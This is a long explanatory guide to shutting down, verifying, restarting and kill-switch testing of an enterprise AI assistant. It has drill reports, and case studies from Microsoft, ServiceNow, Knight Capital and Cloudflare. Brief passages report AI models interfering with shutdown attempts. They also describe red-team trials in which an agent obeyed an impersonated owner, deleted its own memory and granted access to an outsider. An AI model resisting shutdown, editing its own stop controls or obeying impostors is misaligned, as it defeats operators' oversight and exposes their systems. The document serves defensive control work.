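A company that expects a lawsuit or an investigation may have a legal duty to preserve relevant records, so its lawyers should approve any deletion. The original files are often better evidence than the index, but if the assistant showed salary files to the wrong people, the index may be the only record of which passages and permissions it contained at the time.

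The company can keep that record without keeping the index in use. An administrator freezes the index and copies it to storage that neither the assistant nor the crawler can reach. Moving the index to another folder is not enough if the assistant can still search that folder. The copy should be read-only, with its own credentials, a short list of people who may open it and a date for reviewing whether to keep it. The administrator should also record a checksum, a number calculated from the copy that would reveal any later change. After confirming that the copy opens, the administrator can delete the live index.

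Microsoft uses a similar separation for Copilot conversations. When a retention policy requires keeping messages that people have deleted, Microsoft moves them to a separate folder called SubstrateHolds. The jobs that move and delete messages typically take one to seven days, so a message can outlast its deletion date by about a week. These rules don't preserve a copy of the semantic index.

Some evidence is lost unless someone copies it in time. The channel companies use to export ChatGPT conversation logs holds only the last 30 days, according to Reveal's *ChatGPT*, a guide to one tool for collecting them. If a company's lawyers ask for the logs five weeks after it shuts down its workspace, the export will no longer include the day of the shutdown.

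Preservation can also conflict with a duty to delete, for instance when the index contains personal data that the company had no right to collect. The company can reduce this conflict by keeping a copy of only the affected passages, their permissions and the logs of who saw them, and deleting everything else.

### When to leave the index running

Services other than the assistant may use the same index. Microsoft describes semantic indexing as an improvement to its ordinary search, and Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that Copilot Search, which uses the semantic index, might replace the older Microsoft Search. Shutting down such an index to stop a chatbot could leave thousands of employees unable to find their files.

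Leaving the index on is reasonable if another service needs it, a named person is responsible for it, and the assistant can no longer query it. The crawler must also keep running, or searches will return outdated text and apply outdated permissions. The shutdown record should state that indexing continues and why. Otherwise, someone who later tests the shutdown with a marker document will find it in the index and may conclude that the shutdown failed.

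Leaving indexing on is an oversight if nobody decided to do so. Suppose the example assistant's index has no other users and its crawler keeps running after the company retires the assistant. The crawler would make 96 small passes and a full one each day, copying every new contract and salary file into a store that no one uses or checks. An intruder who found that store would have a current, searchable copy of the company's documents.

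## Checking that the service has stopped, and restarting it

An overlooked crawler can run for months because nothing on an employee's screen shows it. Someone has to look for it after the shutdown, and a greyed-out button or a "disabled" status is weak evidence that it has stopped.

The app on an employee's computer shows or hides the button based on licence and account information that may be out of date, while the service behind it is a separate program that accepts or rejects requests under its own rules. A "disabled" status usually shows only the setting an administrator chose. A program that started before the setting changed, or that never reads it, can keep running.

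Microsoft's *Classic Outlook Copilot Chat appears available for GCC-M users* (2025) describes a fault that left Copilot Chat in the left-hand bar of classic Outlook for Windows for some users after administrators had removed their Copilot licences or blocked the Copilot app in the admin center. The fault affected customers in one of Microsoft's clouds for US government bodies. A separate policy on web search still applied, and people who tried Chat with web search disallowed might get an error message. Microsoft scheduled a fix for 8 July 2025 and expected to finish a matching change to its servers by 11 July. Until then, an administrator who checked only the admin center would have seen that the app was correctly blocked and missed the fault.

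The opposite fault appeared in 2026. After an update, some people who were entitled to use Copilot found its buttons missing or greyed out in classic Outlook, though Copilot still worked in Outlook on the web and in its own app. Microsoft's *Copilot buttons are missing in classic Outlook for Windows* (2026) traces the fault to account information that Outlook failed to retrieve.

### A SharePoint setting that lost its effect

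A setting that works when checked can also stop working later. Copilot in SharePoint answers questions and creates pages and lists on a company's sites. During its preview, an administrator could keep it off every site by setting KnowledgeAgentScope to "NoSites", or exclude up to 100 named sites.

In mid-June 2026, Microsoft began turning on Copilot in SharePoint automatically for everyone with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in SharePoint (preview)* said that administrators' earlier opt-outs still applied, but that the process would change when the preview ended. The page still listed "NoSites" as the default, although the feature was now on by default. Topedia Blog's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites* (2026) advised administrators who had never set the value to set "NoSites" explicitly.

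That advice soon became outdated. *Microsoft plans to enable Copilot in SharePoint on all sites* (Asböck, 2026) quoted a new passage in Microsoft's documentation that retired these controls. Microsoft would honour existing settings only until 1 November 2026. As of 27 September, it had updated the documentation but wasn't actively announcing the change.

Microsoft named two replacements for KnowledgeAgentScope, but neither does quite the same thing. In the preview, Site AI settings let a site's owner hide the Copilot button only from visitors. Restricted Content Discovery removes Copilot from a site, but it also hides the site's files from organisation-wide search. The command that displays KnowledgeAgentScope may still return "NoSites" when that value no longer has any effect, so it is better to check by opening a formerly excluded site from an ordinary licensed account.

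Shutdown scripts can go out of date in the same way. Microsoft retired a command for federated connectors and moved the connectors under a general setting for allowed types of agent. Asböck, in *Retirement of the Set-FederatedConnectorToggle PowerShell cmdlet*, told administrators to update their scripts before 25 August 2026 if they used the command. The shutdown record should therefore include the date when each setting is next due to be checked.

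### Stronger evidence

A working AI service leaves traces in several places, and most of them are outside its interface.

| Sign of a stop | Where to look | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No model calls | The provider's usage record for each key, and later the bill | Calls under another account's key, models on the company's own computers, and jobs that don't use a model |
| No credential use | Logs in the connected systems, such as calendar and email | Webhook posts, which involve no account, and jobs that run under an employee's login |
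| No outgoing traffic | Network logs for the assistant's servers | Programs on a vendor's servers, or on the computer of someone who has stolen a token |
| A queue that no longer shrinks | Two counts, a few minutes apart | Work that bypasses the queue, tasks that workers have already collected, and a queue that refills as fast as it empties |
| No new index entries | The time of the newest entry | A crawler that reads files but fails to store them, and quiet periods when no document changes |

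The quickest way to check that the service has stopped is to watch the number of tasks in the queue. After a controlled halt, the example assistant should have 1,192 tasks in storage. If all eight workers were still running and no new tasks arrived, the count would fall to 1,112 within five minutes.

The logs of the connected systems are a better record of credential use than the identity system's sign-in log, because a program can keep using a valid access token without signing in again.

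A log may show no activity because it is broken, even if the service is still running. Before the shutdown, an administrator should send a harmless request through each part of the service and confirm that it appears in the right log. After the shutdown, the administrator can use a separate test account to check the connected systems' logs in the same way. If a test entry doesn't appear in the calendar's log, for example, the absence of entries from the assistant isn't evidence that it has stopped.

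### A checking procedure

The following checks look for activity that the logs may have missed. Some need preparation before the shutdown.

1. **Try every entrance from an ordinary account.** Administrators may have exemptions or different licences, so their own accounts are a poor test. For the example assistant, the tester sends a question to the web chat, the messaging bot and the API, and notes the time and the exact reply. An "access denied" message from the API is a good sign. A polite refusal in full sentences may be a bad one, because the model may have written it.

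2. **Place a marker document.** This is a harmless file containing an invented phrase, such as "copper heron 4471", that appears nowhere else. The tester saves it after the shutdown in a folder that the crawler used to read, then searches the index for the phrase once the next full crawl would have finished. If the phrase turns up, indexing is still running. A second marker, indexed before the shutdown, shows whether the search itself works. If the assistant's own search is blocked, an administrator has to query the index directly.

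A marker in a site that only one person can open would never appear in Microsoft's shared index. New files can also take a day to enter that index, so a test after ten minutes would prove little.

3. **Fire a harmless test trigger.** Before the shutdown, the team creates a workflow that starts when a file arrives in a test folder and does nothing except add a line to a log. Afterwards, someone puts a file in the folder. Creating the workflow after the shutdown would be a weaker test, because some controls block new jobs and leave existing ones running. The tester should look at the trigger as well as the result. Azure Logic Apps, for example, keeps a trigger history that lists every attempt, according to Microsoft. An attempt with no result could mean that the trigger is still on and only a later step failed.

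4. **Ask the provider for written confirmation.** Only the provider can see some parts of the service, such as background requests on its servers. "Is it off?" invites a vague answer. It is better to ask when the company's account last called the model, whether any scheduled tasks or background requests remain, and whether the provider has deleted the stored data or only stopped using it. The company usually can't verify the reply, but a dated answer to a specific question is useful if activity appears later.

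The team can also use these results to calculate the time to stop, which runs from the order to the last action by any part of the service. Suppose an administrator gave the order at 10:00 and the workers made their last call 30 seconds later. The time to stop appears to be 30 seconds, but if the email system's log shows that a forgotten script sent a message at 10:41, it is at least 41 minutes. Before comparing times from different systems, the team should check that the systems' clocks agree.

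### How long to watch

Monitoring should continue for longer than the longest gap between scheduled runs. After the 10:00 shutdown on Monday, an administrator can tell by 10:05 whether the queue is still moving. The 60-minute access tokens expire by 11:00. The next full crawl is scheduled for 02:00 on Tuesday and should not run. By 10:00 the following Monday, all 37 daily and weekly workflows will have passed at least one scheduled start. If none has run, that is good evidence that the schedules are off.

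A week without activity may not show that the monthly workflow has stopped, because its next run could be more than three weeks later. The administrator should open the workflow's trigger in the scheduler, confirm that it is disabled, and check that no copy of the schedule exists elsewhere. It also helps to check the logs the day after the workflow's usual date.

Jobs that start in response to events don't run at fixed intervals. Suppose the company also has a workflow that starts whenever a supplier complains, which happens about twice a week. If complaints arrive independently, the chance of none in a given week is e⁻², or about 14%, so a week without a run could easily mean that nobody complained. The chance of no complaints in two weeks is only about 2%, but sending a test complaint shows the same day whether the workflow still runs.

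### What schedulers do with missed runs

Turning a service back on can start a burst of old work. If the example assistant is off from 10:00 on Monday to 10:00 on Thursday, it misses 288 small crawls (four an hour for 72 hours), three full crawls and three of purchasing's 07:00 summaries. Some schedulers make up missed runs and others skip them. The 1,192 queued tasks are also still in storage.

| Scheduler or trigger | What happens to missed work |
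|---|---|
| Kubernetes CronJob without a starting deadline | Missed Jobs are due to start immediately |
| Kubernetes CronJob with a starting deadline | Runs past the deadline don't start |
| Logic Apps: Recurrence trigger | Missed runs may never happen |
| Logic Apps: Sliding Window trigger | Missed runs take place |
| Logic Apps: trigger that checks for new items | It fires for every item since the last run |
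| Hatchet: event or manual request during a pause | The run waits in the queue, then starts |

#### Kubernetes

Kubernetes counts every run that falls within a suspension as missed. An engineer on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's technical staff track their work, found the documentation unclear about what happens when the suspension is lifted. After the 288 missed crawls, Kubernetes could start one new crawl or a great many.

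Missed runs could also keep the crawler from restarting. Platform9's *Kubernetes CronJobs Failed with Error "too many missed start time (> 100)"* explains that a CronJob with more than 100 missed runs doesn't start and logs an error instead. A crawl scheduled every 15 minutes would pass that limit after about 25 hours, so a three-day stop could leave the crawler off while everyone believes it is back. Engineers can prevent this by setting a starting deadline, the maximum delay after which a run may still start. With a deadline of ten minutes, Kubernetes ignores all but the most recent missed crawl. Behaviour may differ between versions, so engineers should try this on a test schedule first.

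Kubernetes can also prevent one CronJob's runs from overlapping, but it has no such limit across different CronJobs. If each of the example assistant's 38 workflows had its own CronJob, lifting every suspension at once could start many workflows together.

#### Logic Apps and Power Automate

In Azure Logic Apps, what happens on restart depends on the workflow's trigger. Microsoft's *Set up a workflow that handles consecutive or contiguous data chunks* describes the Sliding Window trigger, which processes runs missed because of a disruption or a disabled workflow. Microsoft recommends it over the Recurrence trigger when a workflow must not miss a run. Microsoft also describes some workflows, deployed in a disabled state from a template, whose Recurrence trigger fires as soon as someone enables them.

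A trigger that checks for new items stores the position where it stopped. When an operator turns the workflow back on, the trigger fires for everything that has arrived since, unless the operator clears this position first. For the Standard version, Microsoft tells operators to do this by editing any part of each workflow's trigger and saving the change before the restart.

Power Automate, the related tool for office staff, can behave similarly. A post on Microsoft's user forum gives the example of a workflow that monitors a SharePoint list. When its owner turned it back on after a day, it picked up every change made since it was turned off. A contributor to Microsoft Tech Community suggests adding a step that ends the run immediately after the trigger, before turning the workflow on. The old events then trigger runs that do nothing, and the owner can remove the step afterwards. An answer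 on Microsoft's question-and-answer site suggests another safeguard, a condition that lets the workflow act only on items from the last 10 or 15 minutes.

### Deciding what to discard

The example assistant doesn't need any of the 288 small crawls, because one full crawl reads the current version of every document. If the workflow can read older emails, one purchasing summary covering all three days is more useful than three separate ones. Reminders for past meetings should be discarded.

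Orders and payments need more care. Someone in purchasing may have read the supplier emails and placed the orders by hand during the stop. If the workflow processes the same emails after the restart, the company will place those orders twice. Before any worker process starts, the workflow's owner should compare the missed work with what staff did and delete any tasks already done.

### A staged restart

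A restart should wait until someone has found the cause of the problem and tested the fix, the logs are working, and a named person has approved the restart. The team also needs to know that it can stop the service again, which it can check with a rehearsal. The team can then restart the parts in roughly the reverse of the shutdown order.

1. **Settle the old work.** With the workers off, the owners decide which of the 1,192 tasks to keep. Engineers save a copy of the queue, delete the rest and clear any stored trigger positions.
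2. **Renew permissions.** The security team secures the place where the assistant keeps its tokens and issues new credentials, instead of reviving the old ones. This is a good time to remove access that nobody can justify. A re-enabled account may take more than half an hour to work in Exchange, so an early failure doesn't necessarily mean that the connector is broken.
3. **Update the index.** The crawler makes its full pass before anyone can search. The tester can then check that the marker document has appeared.
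4. **Start one worker.** It should begin with a few tasks that only read data. One worker completes two tasks a minute and makes six calls to other systems, so a higher rate in the logs means that something else is running. At that speed, it would need almost ten hours for all 1,192 tasks. If the first batch is correct, the engineer can add the other seven workers.
5. **Enable the triggers one at a time.** Workflows that write summaries come before those that send messages or place orders. Each should complete a normal run before the next one starts.
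6. **Reopen the entrances.** A small group of employees tries the web chat first, followed by everyone else. The messaging bot and the API come back separately.

If a fault appears, the team can stop the part it restarted last and leave the others running while it investigates. Restarting several parts at once saves time but makes the cause of a fault harder to find. The monthly workflow may not run until weeks after the rest of the service has restarted, and its owner should watch that first run.

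## Building and testing a kill switch

An engineer shutting down the example assistant by hand has to work through about ten controls, some of which need a separate command for each workflow. A kill switch, prepared in advance, carries out the same steps on one authorised order. Here, it could be a small program on its own server that blocks the entrances, disables the triggers, halts the workers and revokes the credentials. It would then list the commands that succeeded and retry the rest.

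### Stop controls in existing products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents and lists a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others, Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, had no documented stop option even though they can run autonomously. These figures don't account for the remaining six. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

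Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers, and did not test the controls. Some agents may therefore have stop options that aren't documented, or documented ones that don't work. The figures are as of 31 December 2025, and there appears to be no later count, although products have changed since. ServiceNow, whose agents are among the 30, introduced two kill switches in 2026.

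Even a product with stop controls may need several commands to shut down. Okta, which sells software that manages logins, says that using its kill switch for AI agents means disabling the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises it. ServiceNow demonstrated an "AI Kill Switch" in May 2026. For customers who couldn't wait for its release, the company listed separate measures, such as cancelling a running workflow from its menu, ending the underlying process, and turning off the trigger so that the workflow wouldn't start again.

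Missing controls also appear in the record of AI incidents. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained. When an agentic system could have been stopped but wasn't, the technical means were usually missing, rather than the legal authority.

### Enforcement outside the model

In some experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a kill switch should work without the model's cooperation. One way is to send all of an agent's requests through a gateway, an ordinary program that can block them. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting other programs, offers a switch that blocks an agent at the gateway in front of the model. The gateway identifies the agent from verified details in its access token. Administrators have to register each agent beforehand, so an unregistered agent could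 be hard to target.

This gateway doesn't stop instructions the model has already issued, so the example assistant needs a second gateway between the orchestrator and the connectors. This puts the switch at two of Perez's six sites.

The assistant's accounts should have no permission to change the gateways' rules, restart workers or read the switch's credentials. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could edit their own operating instructions. A stop rule saved there would have offered little protection, because the agent, or anyone who persuaded it, could have deleted the rule.

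Outside enforcement adds another component that can fail. Every request takes slightly longer, and if a gateway breaks down, the assistant stops working even though nothing is wrong with it.

### From one tool to the whole service

In *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling*, AWS calls it disproportionate to take a whole agent offline because one feature is faulty. It recommends switches at the gateway that each disable a single tool, with a fallback for each tool. MuleSoft offers ways to stop a single request, a session, one running copy of an agent, or everything belonging to a customer.

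Four scopes would probably be enough for the example assistant.

| Scope | When to use it | What still runs |
|---|---|---|
| One connector | The assistant is emailing the wrong people | Everything that doesn't send email |
| One workflow | Purchasing's workflow is placing faulty orders | The web chat and the other 37 workflows |
| All background processes | Several jobs are misbehaving, but the answers in the chat are correct | The web chat, messaging bot and API |
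| The whole service | Nobody knows the cause, or credentials may have leaked | Logging and the kill switch itself |

People are more willing to use a kill switch with a narrow scope, because a mistake disrupts less. But each scope needs its own tests, and someone in a hurry may choose one that is too narrow. A sensible default is to stop the whole service if the cause isn't clear within a minute or two, then restore the parts that prove harmless.

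### Checking who gave the order

An agent that obeys anyone who tells it to stop is also a problem. In one of Shapira and colleagues' trials, a researcher who didn't own the agent Ash changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID hadn't changed and refused the researcher's requests. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of ownership.

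A researcher impersonating the owner ordered Ash to shut down the system. According to the trial's summary, Ash complied, but a figure caption describes it only as beginning to prepare the shutdown. The researcher also got Ash to delete the files that held its memory and settings, and to give someone else administrative access. Several other researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed, so a few unsuccessful attempts don't prove that an agent is safe from impostors.

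Giving the agent its owner's permanent user ID would help on Discord, but the agent would still decide who may give orders. It is safer to send stop orders to the kill switch, which accepts them only from people who have signed in with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Each order should also contain the time and a single-use number, so that nobody can resend a copy of an old order.

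The switch should also reject orders from other agents, except a monitoring program that the company has specifically approved. In another trial, an outsider persuaded Ash to follow a set of rules that the outsider could edit. One rule created an "Agents' Security Test Day", on which Ash emailed another agent, Flux, to try to make it shut down.

If signing in takes 30 seconds, the example assistant's workers can make another 24 calls before the switch receives the order. The company could allow a simpler, faster sign-in for stopping one workflow, where a false order would do little damage, but still require the stricter one to stop the whole service.

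### A control path that works during a failure

A stop order must not depend on the service it is meant to stop. If the example assistant's kill switch put the order at the back of the ordinary queue, behind 1,200 tasks, a worker would reach it at about 11:15, when there would be nothing left to stop. An order sent through the messaging bot would fail if the bot was the faulty part.

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, found such dependencies after large outages in November and December 2025. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's own security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed to fix the problems. In November, many customers also couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether visitors are human, and Turnstile had failed.

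Cloudflare later created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services. Its emergency access had covered only a handful of people and a limited set of tools.

The example assistant's switch should run on a separate server and have its own network connection and login. Someone should also keep written instructions outside the company's file system. Intruders could also use this second way into the system, so the security team should store the emergency credentials separately, receive an alert whenever anyone uses them, and replace them after each use.

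### Permission that expires

A stop order may never reach a worker process whose network connection has failed. An alternative is to let workers run only while they hold a short-lived permit from a separate control service. If the service stops renewing permits, all work ends when the current ones expire, without a stop order.

Suppose each worker requests a new permit at a fixed interval R, and each permit lasts for a longer time L, so that one lost message doesn't interrupt the work. The worker checks its permit before every call to another system. After a stop order, the control service issues no more permits. In the worst case, a worker renewed its permit just before the order and starts its last call just before the permit expires. If a call takes at most time c, then:

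time to stop ≤ L + c

If a permit lasts for three renewal intervals, the time to stop is at most 3R + c. Renewing more often therefore lowers this limit, but it also makes accidental outages more likely, because a worker that was about to renew when the control service fails has only 2R left on its permit.

The table applies this to the example assistant, with eight workers and calls that take ten seconds each.

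| Renewal interval | Permit lasts | Longest time to stop | Most calls after the order | Control service failure that the assistant can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 minute | 1 minute 10 seconds | 56 | 40 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes 10 seconds | 728 | 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 10 seconds | 2,888 | 40 minutes |

If permits must be renewed every 20 seconds, a control service that takes a minute to restart would halt the whole assistant during normal operation. A second control service reduces that risk, but both must receive the stop order. Otherwise, one will keep renewing permits after the other has stopped.

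Permits work best as a backup to a direct order to stop, which can halt the example assistant's workers within 30 seconds. The connectors should also check permits, because a forgotten script may have no code to do so. Access tokens, which programs renew automatically, provide a weaker version of the same protection.

A much longer renewal period can catch abandoned jobs. If the owner of each workflow had to renew its permission every three months, a job that ran each morning but that no one used would eventually stop. A useful workflow would also stop if its owner was on holiday when the renewal was due, unless a colleague received the reminder too.

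### ServiceNow's two kill switches

ServiceNow sells software for managing IT requests and other office work. Its AI agents can start automatically when a record, such as a report of a broken laptop, meets a chosen condition. A badly written condition can let the same record start an agent repeatedly, and the customer pays for each run.

ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a control for this fault. The software logs every time a trigger starts an agent, and a daily job checks the log. By default, a trigger crosses the threshold when at least 25 records have each started the agent five times in 24 hours. The job counts the consecutive days on which this happens and emails a warning on each of the first three. On the third day it also disables the trigger, but only if an administrator has changed the mode from the default, "warn_only", to "enforce".

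ServiceNow's *Combined Now Assist AI Agents release notes* describes the feature as automatically disabling an agent. A customer who read only that description could think the protection was already on.

The delay depends on when the fault starts. Suppose a fault takes t hours to reach the threshold, and each run of the job examines the previous 24 hours. If the fault reaches the threshold just before a run, the job disables the trigger two runs later, t + 48 hours after the fault began. If it reaches the threshold just after a run, the job doesn't count it until the next day, and the delay is t + 72 hours. A fault that takes an hour to reach the threshold can therefore continue for 73 hours, and a slow one for almost four days. By then the agent has run at least 375 times, because the threshold amounts to 125 runs a day.

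This control works for a slow waste of money, where a few days of extra charges are tolerable, but it is unsuitable for stopping harm because the example assistant's workers, at full speed, would make 210,240 calls in 73 hours. The job also counts only repeated runs on the same record, so an agent that sent one wrong email to each of 1,200 customers would never cross the threshold.

An administrator who uses this feature should turn on enforce mode and check who receives the warnings, which go to the people who created the trigger and the agent. Some of them may have left the company. ServiceNow doesn't specify what happens to runs already in progress when the job disables the trigger. If someone turns the trigger back on without fixing it, the count restarts from the first day.

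For emergencies, ServiceNow has a separate manual control called "AI agent containment (kill switch)". The *AI Control Tower release notes* (2026) describe it in the current release, named Brazil. Staff can deactivate any managed agent from its record, whether or not the software has detected a problem. A new role lets security staff do this without wider administrative access. With an extra connection, staff can also use the control on agents in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents.

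Staff can now retry a containment that failed or only partly worked, which is useful because one click may not stop everything. The release notes don't list how long stopping takes, so customers have to measure it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent share orders to exchanges. A daily check like ServiceNow's would have been far too slow to help.

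The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to old code. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was filled, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg, so on 1 August some customer orders activated the old code on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending out orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

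In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. It also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it behaved abnormally, and no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those coming in. One account that filled with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the program that sent the orders. Senior staff could see the shares accumulating on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits and lagged because of the heavy trading.

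From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The example assistant could include the comparison that Knight lacked. Each task normally makes three calls, so a program outside the model could halt any worker that makes more than ten calls on one task. This would sometimes stop an unusual but legitimate task, but stopping one worker by mistake does little harm, and an engineer can raise the limit if it happens often.

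### Cloudflare's kill switch outage

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare caused an outage by using a kill switch. The company was changing its firewall, which blocks malicious web requests, to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a common tool for building websites. An internal testing tool didn't work with the change, so staff decided to turn it off. Cloudflare (2025) reports that they used an established kill switch and followed its standard procedure.

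The switch disables individual firewall rules. Cloudflare had used it several times before, but never on a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules. When it did, the software correctly skipped the rule, but a mistake that had been in the code for years made it try to read the results the rule would have produced. There were none, so the software failed and returned error pages to visitors.

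The outage lasted about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. It affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, all of whom used an older version of its software with a particular set of rules. Staff declared an incident within three minutes, after automated alerts, but didn't reverse the change until 09:11.

The change spread widely because Cloudflare sent it to its whole network within seconds. The company normally releases new software in stages and checks for errors at each stage, but it hadn't done this for changes to settings. It has since made staged releases of settings a priority.

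A kill switch can't wait hours for a staged release, but it can make a brief check. The example assistant's switch could halt one worker, spend five seconds confirming that nothing else has failed, and then halt the other seven. Those seven would make about four calls during the check.

The Cloudflare outage of December 5, 2025 is a reason to test kill switches rather than avoid them. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on the software reliability blog Surfing Complexity, argues that systems will always eventually behave in unexpected ways, so their operators need plenty of controls they can change immediately.

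### A test programme

Tests should cover every scope and every kind of process that the switch is supposed to stop. Repeating the same successful test isn't enough, because Cloudflare's switch had worked until staff used it on a new type of rule. A practical testing programme starts where mistakes would do little harm.

1. Rehearse on a copy. Engineers set up a second version of the assistant with test accounts and invented documents, then halt it in the middle of tasks. They should first check that its connectors lead only to test systems, or the rehearsal may send real emails. A copy is a good place to try an immediate halt and to cut off the control service. It will probably lack the forgotten scripts and old credentials that make the real service hard to stop.
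2. Stop part of the live service. The team might begin with one harmless workflow, then one connector, then all background processes on a quiet afternoon. It should warn the people affected and have someone ready to restore the part by hand. After these drills succeed, the team can stop the whole service, perhaps twice a year.
3. Hold a surprise drill. A manager creates a harmless fault, such as a workflow that posts the same test message every minute, without warning the engineers on duty. This tests whether anyone notices, can find the instructions and is willing to use the switch. A few people need to know about the drill so that they can end it if a real emergency occurs. In a separate exercise, someone can request a stop from an account with a manager's display name, which the switch should reject.
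4. Repeat the test after every new connector. Each one brings a credential, and perhaps a new program, that the switch may not cover. The team can test only the new part, which should take a few minutes. Changes to the scheduler or to the program that restarts workers need the same check.

Cloudflare also started with small-team exercises, then held a drill with more than 200 people across its engineering department on 7 April 2026.

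Drills are worth running even though they interrupt useful work and can cause real failures. A failure on a quiet afternoon, with the right engineers watching, does much less harm than the same failure in an emergency.

### Measures and a sample drill report

Suppose the company tests the example assistant's kill switch on a Saturday at 10:00. An authorised engineer orders a controlled halt of the whole service while the queue holds 1,200 tasks. The switch returns a success message after 30 seconds. The team keeps watching the logs of the connected systems, orders the restart at 10:30 and writes this report. All the results are hypothetical.

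| Measure | Definition | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the order to the last action by any part of the service | 60 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Actions after the order | Calls that the service made to other systems after the order | No more than 24 | 25 |
| Parts missed | Items still running after the switch reported success | 0 | 1 |
| False stops | Programs that the switch halted but should have left running | 0 | 1 |
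| Time to restore | From the order to restart until every part is running again | 4 hours | 3 hours 40 minutes |

The switch did not stop a script that the company had added two weeks earlier, along with a connector to its expenses system, because nobody had added the script to the switch. It sent one message a minute until an engineer saw it in the expenses system's log and revoked its credential just after the 10:12 message. The script had made 12 of the 25 calls, and the eight workers had made the other 13 as they finished their tasks.

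The false stop affected the legal department's translation tool, which stopped working when the switch withdrew the model key it shared with the assistant.

The company should treat this drill as a failure, even though it exceeded the target by only one call. The script would have continued indefinitely if nobody had read the log, and a faster script could have done much more damage in the same 12 minutes. The team should add the script to the switch, give the translation tool its own key, and repeat the drill. It should also find out why nobody tested the switch when the company added the expenses connector.

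Operators need to count false stops between drills as well, especially if automatic rules can halt the service. If false stops happen every week, staff may start turning the rules off.

A run of successful drills is encouraging but limited evidence that a kill switch works. If a switch fails one time in four and each attempt is independent, it still has about a 6% chance of passing ten drills in a row (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). Ten drills on different parts of the service, at different times and with different people on duty, are more likely to expose a fault than ten repetitions of the same drill.

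## Who inside an organisation may order a shutdown

In the Saturday drill, the order to stop came from an engineer who already had access to the kill switch. In a real emergency, the first person to notice a fault may be a purchasing clerk who has no access and doesn't know who does. Suppose she sees duplicate orders at 10:00 and tells her manager, who emails the assistant's product owner, the person responsible for what it does and how well it serves staff. By the time the product owner reads the email at 10:45, the example assistant's eight workers have made 2,160 calls to other systems. If she had instead phoned an engineer who could order a stop by 10:03, the workers would have made 144 calls by then, plus up to 24 more while finishing their tasks.

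### Noticing, ordering, carrying out and restarting

A shutdown involves four tasks: noticing the danger, ordering the stop, carrying it out and allowing the restart. In a small firm one engineer may do all four, but each has different requirements. Noticing the danger depends on seeing the results of the assistant's work, which the clerk does every day. Ordering the stop takes judgement and recognised authority. Carrying it out takes access and practice, and allowing the restart takes knowledge of what went wrong.

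More people should be able to report a danger or order a stop than approve a restart. A delay in stopping the assistant can allow more harm, while a delay in restarting it usually causes only inconvenience. A mistaken restart can also repeat the original harm.

An engineer who disagrees with a valid order for a reversible stop should obey it and argue afterwards. If the order is to delete data, the engineer should wait for confirmation, because the deletion may be irreversible.

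### What organisations know about their own stop

ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. ISACA, a professional association, polled people who work in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology.

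Respondents were also asked how quickly they "could immediately halt an AI system due to a security incident", in the wording of an earlier summary by ISACA (2026). 56% didn't know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. Of 681 respondents in Europe, 59% didn't know and 21% said half an hour or less, according to SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026).

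These figures measure what individuals know, and an auditor may not know about a procedure that the engineers rehearse every month. ISACA also sells AI training and credentials, so it has an interest in publicising gaps. But the 32% may be too optimistic, because respondents who believe a stop would take under an hour may never have timed one.

ISACA's published results don't cover who may order a halt. The closest question was who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm. Respondents most often named the board or executives (28%), followed by the chief information or technology officer (18%) and the chief information security officer (13%), while 20% didn't know. These answers don't show who could stop a system, because a board can be responsible for harm even if none of its members know how to reach the engineer on call.

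### Five candidates for giving the order

| Candidate | Knowledge | Speed | Conflict of interest | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product owner | Knows what the assistant is for and who depends on it | Slow outside office hours | Strong, because an outage reflects badly on the owner's product | Stopping too late |
| Engineer on call | Knows the controls and can read the logs | Minutes, day or night | Moderate, because the engineer may have built the faulty part | Underestimating harm outside the software |
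| Security or risk function | Knows about misuse and stolen credentials, but may not know the software well | Minutes, if someone is always on duty | Weak, though it may take more blame for a breach than for an outage | Stopping too much |
| Senior management | Knows the legal and commercial stakes, but few technical details | Often the slowest | Mixed, because managers answer for both the harm and the lost work | Waiting for more information |
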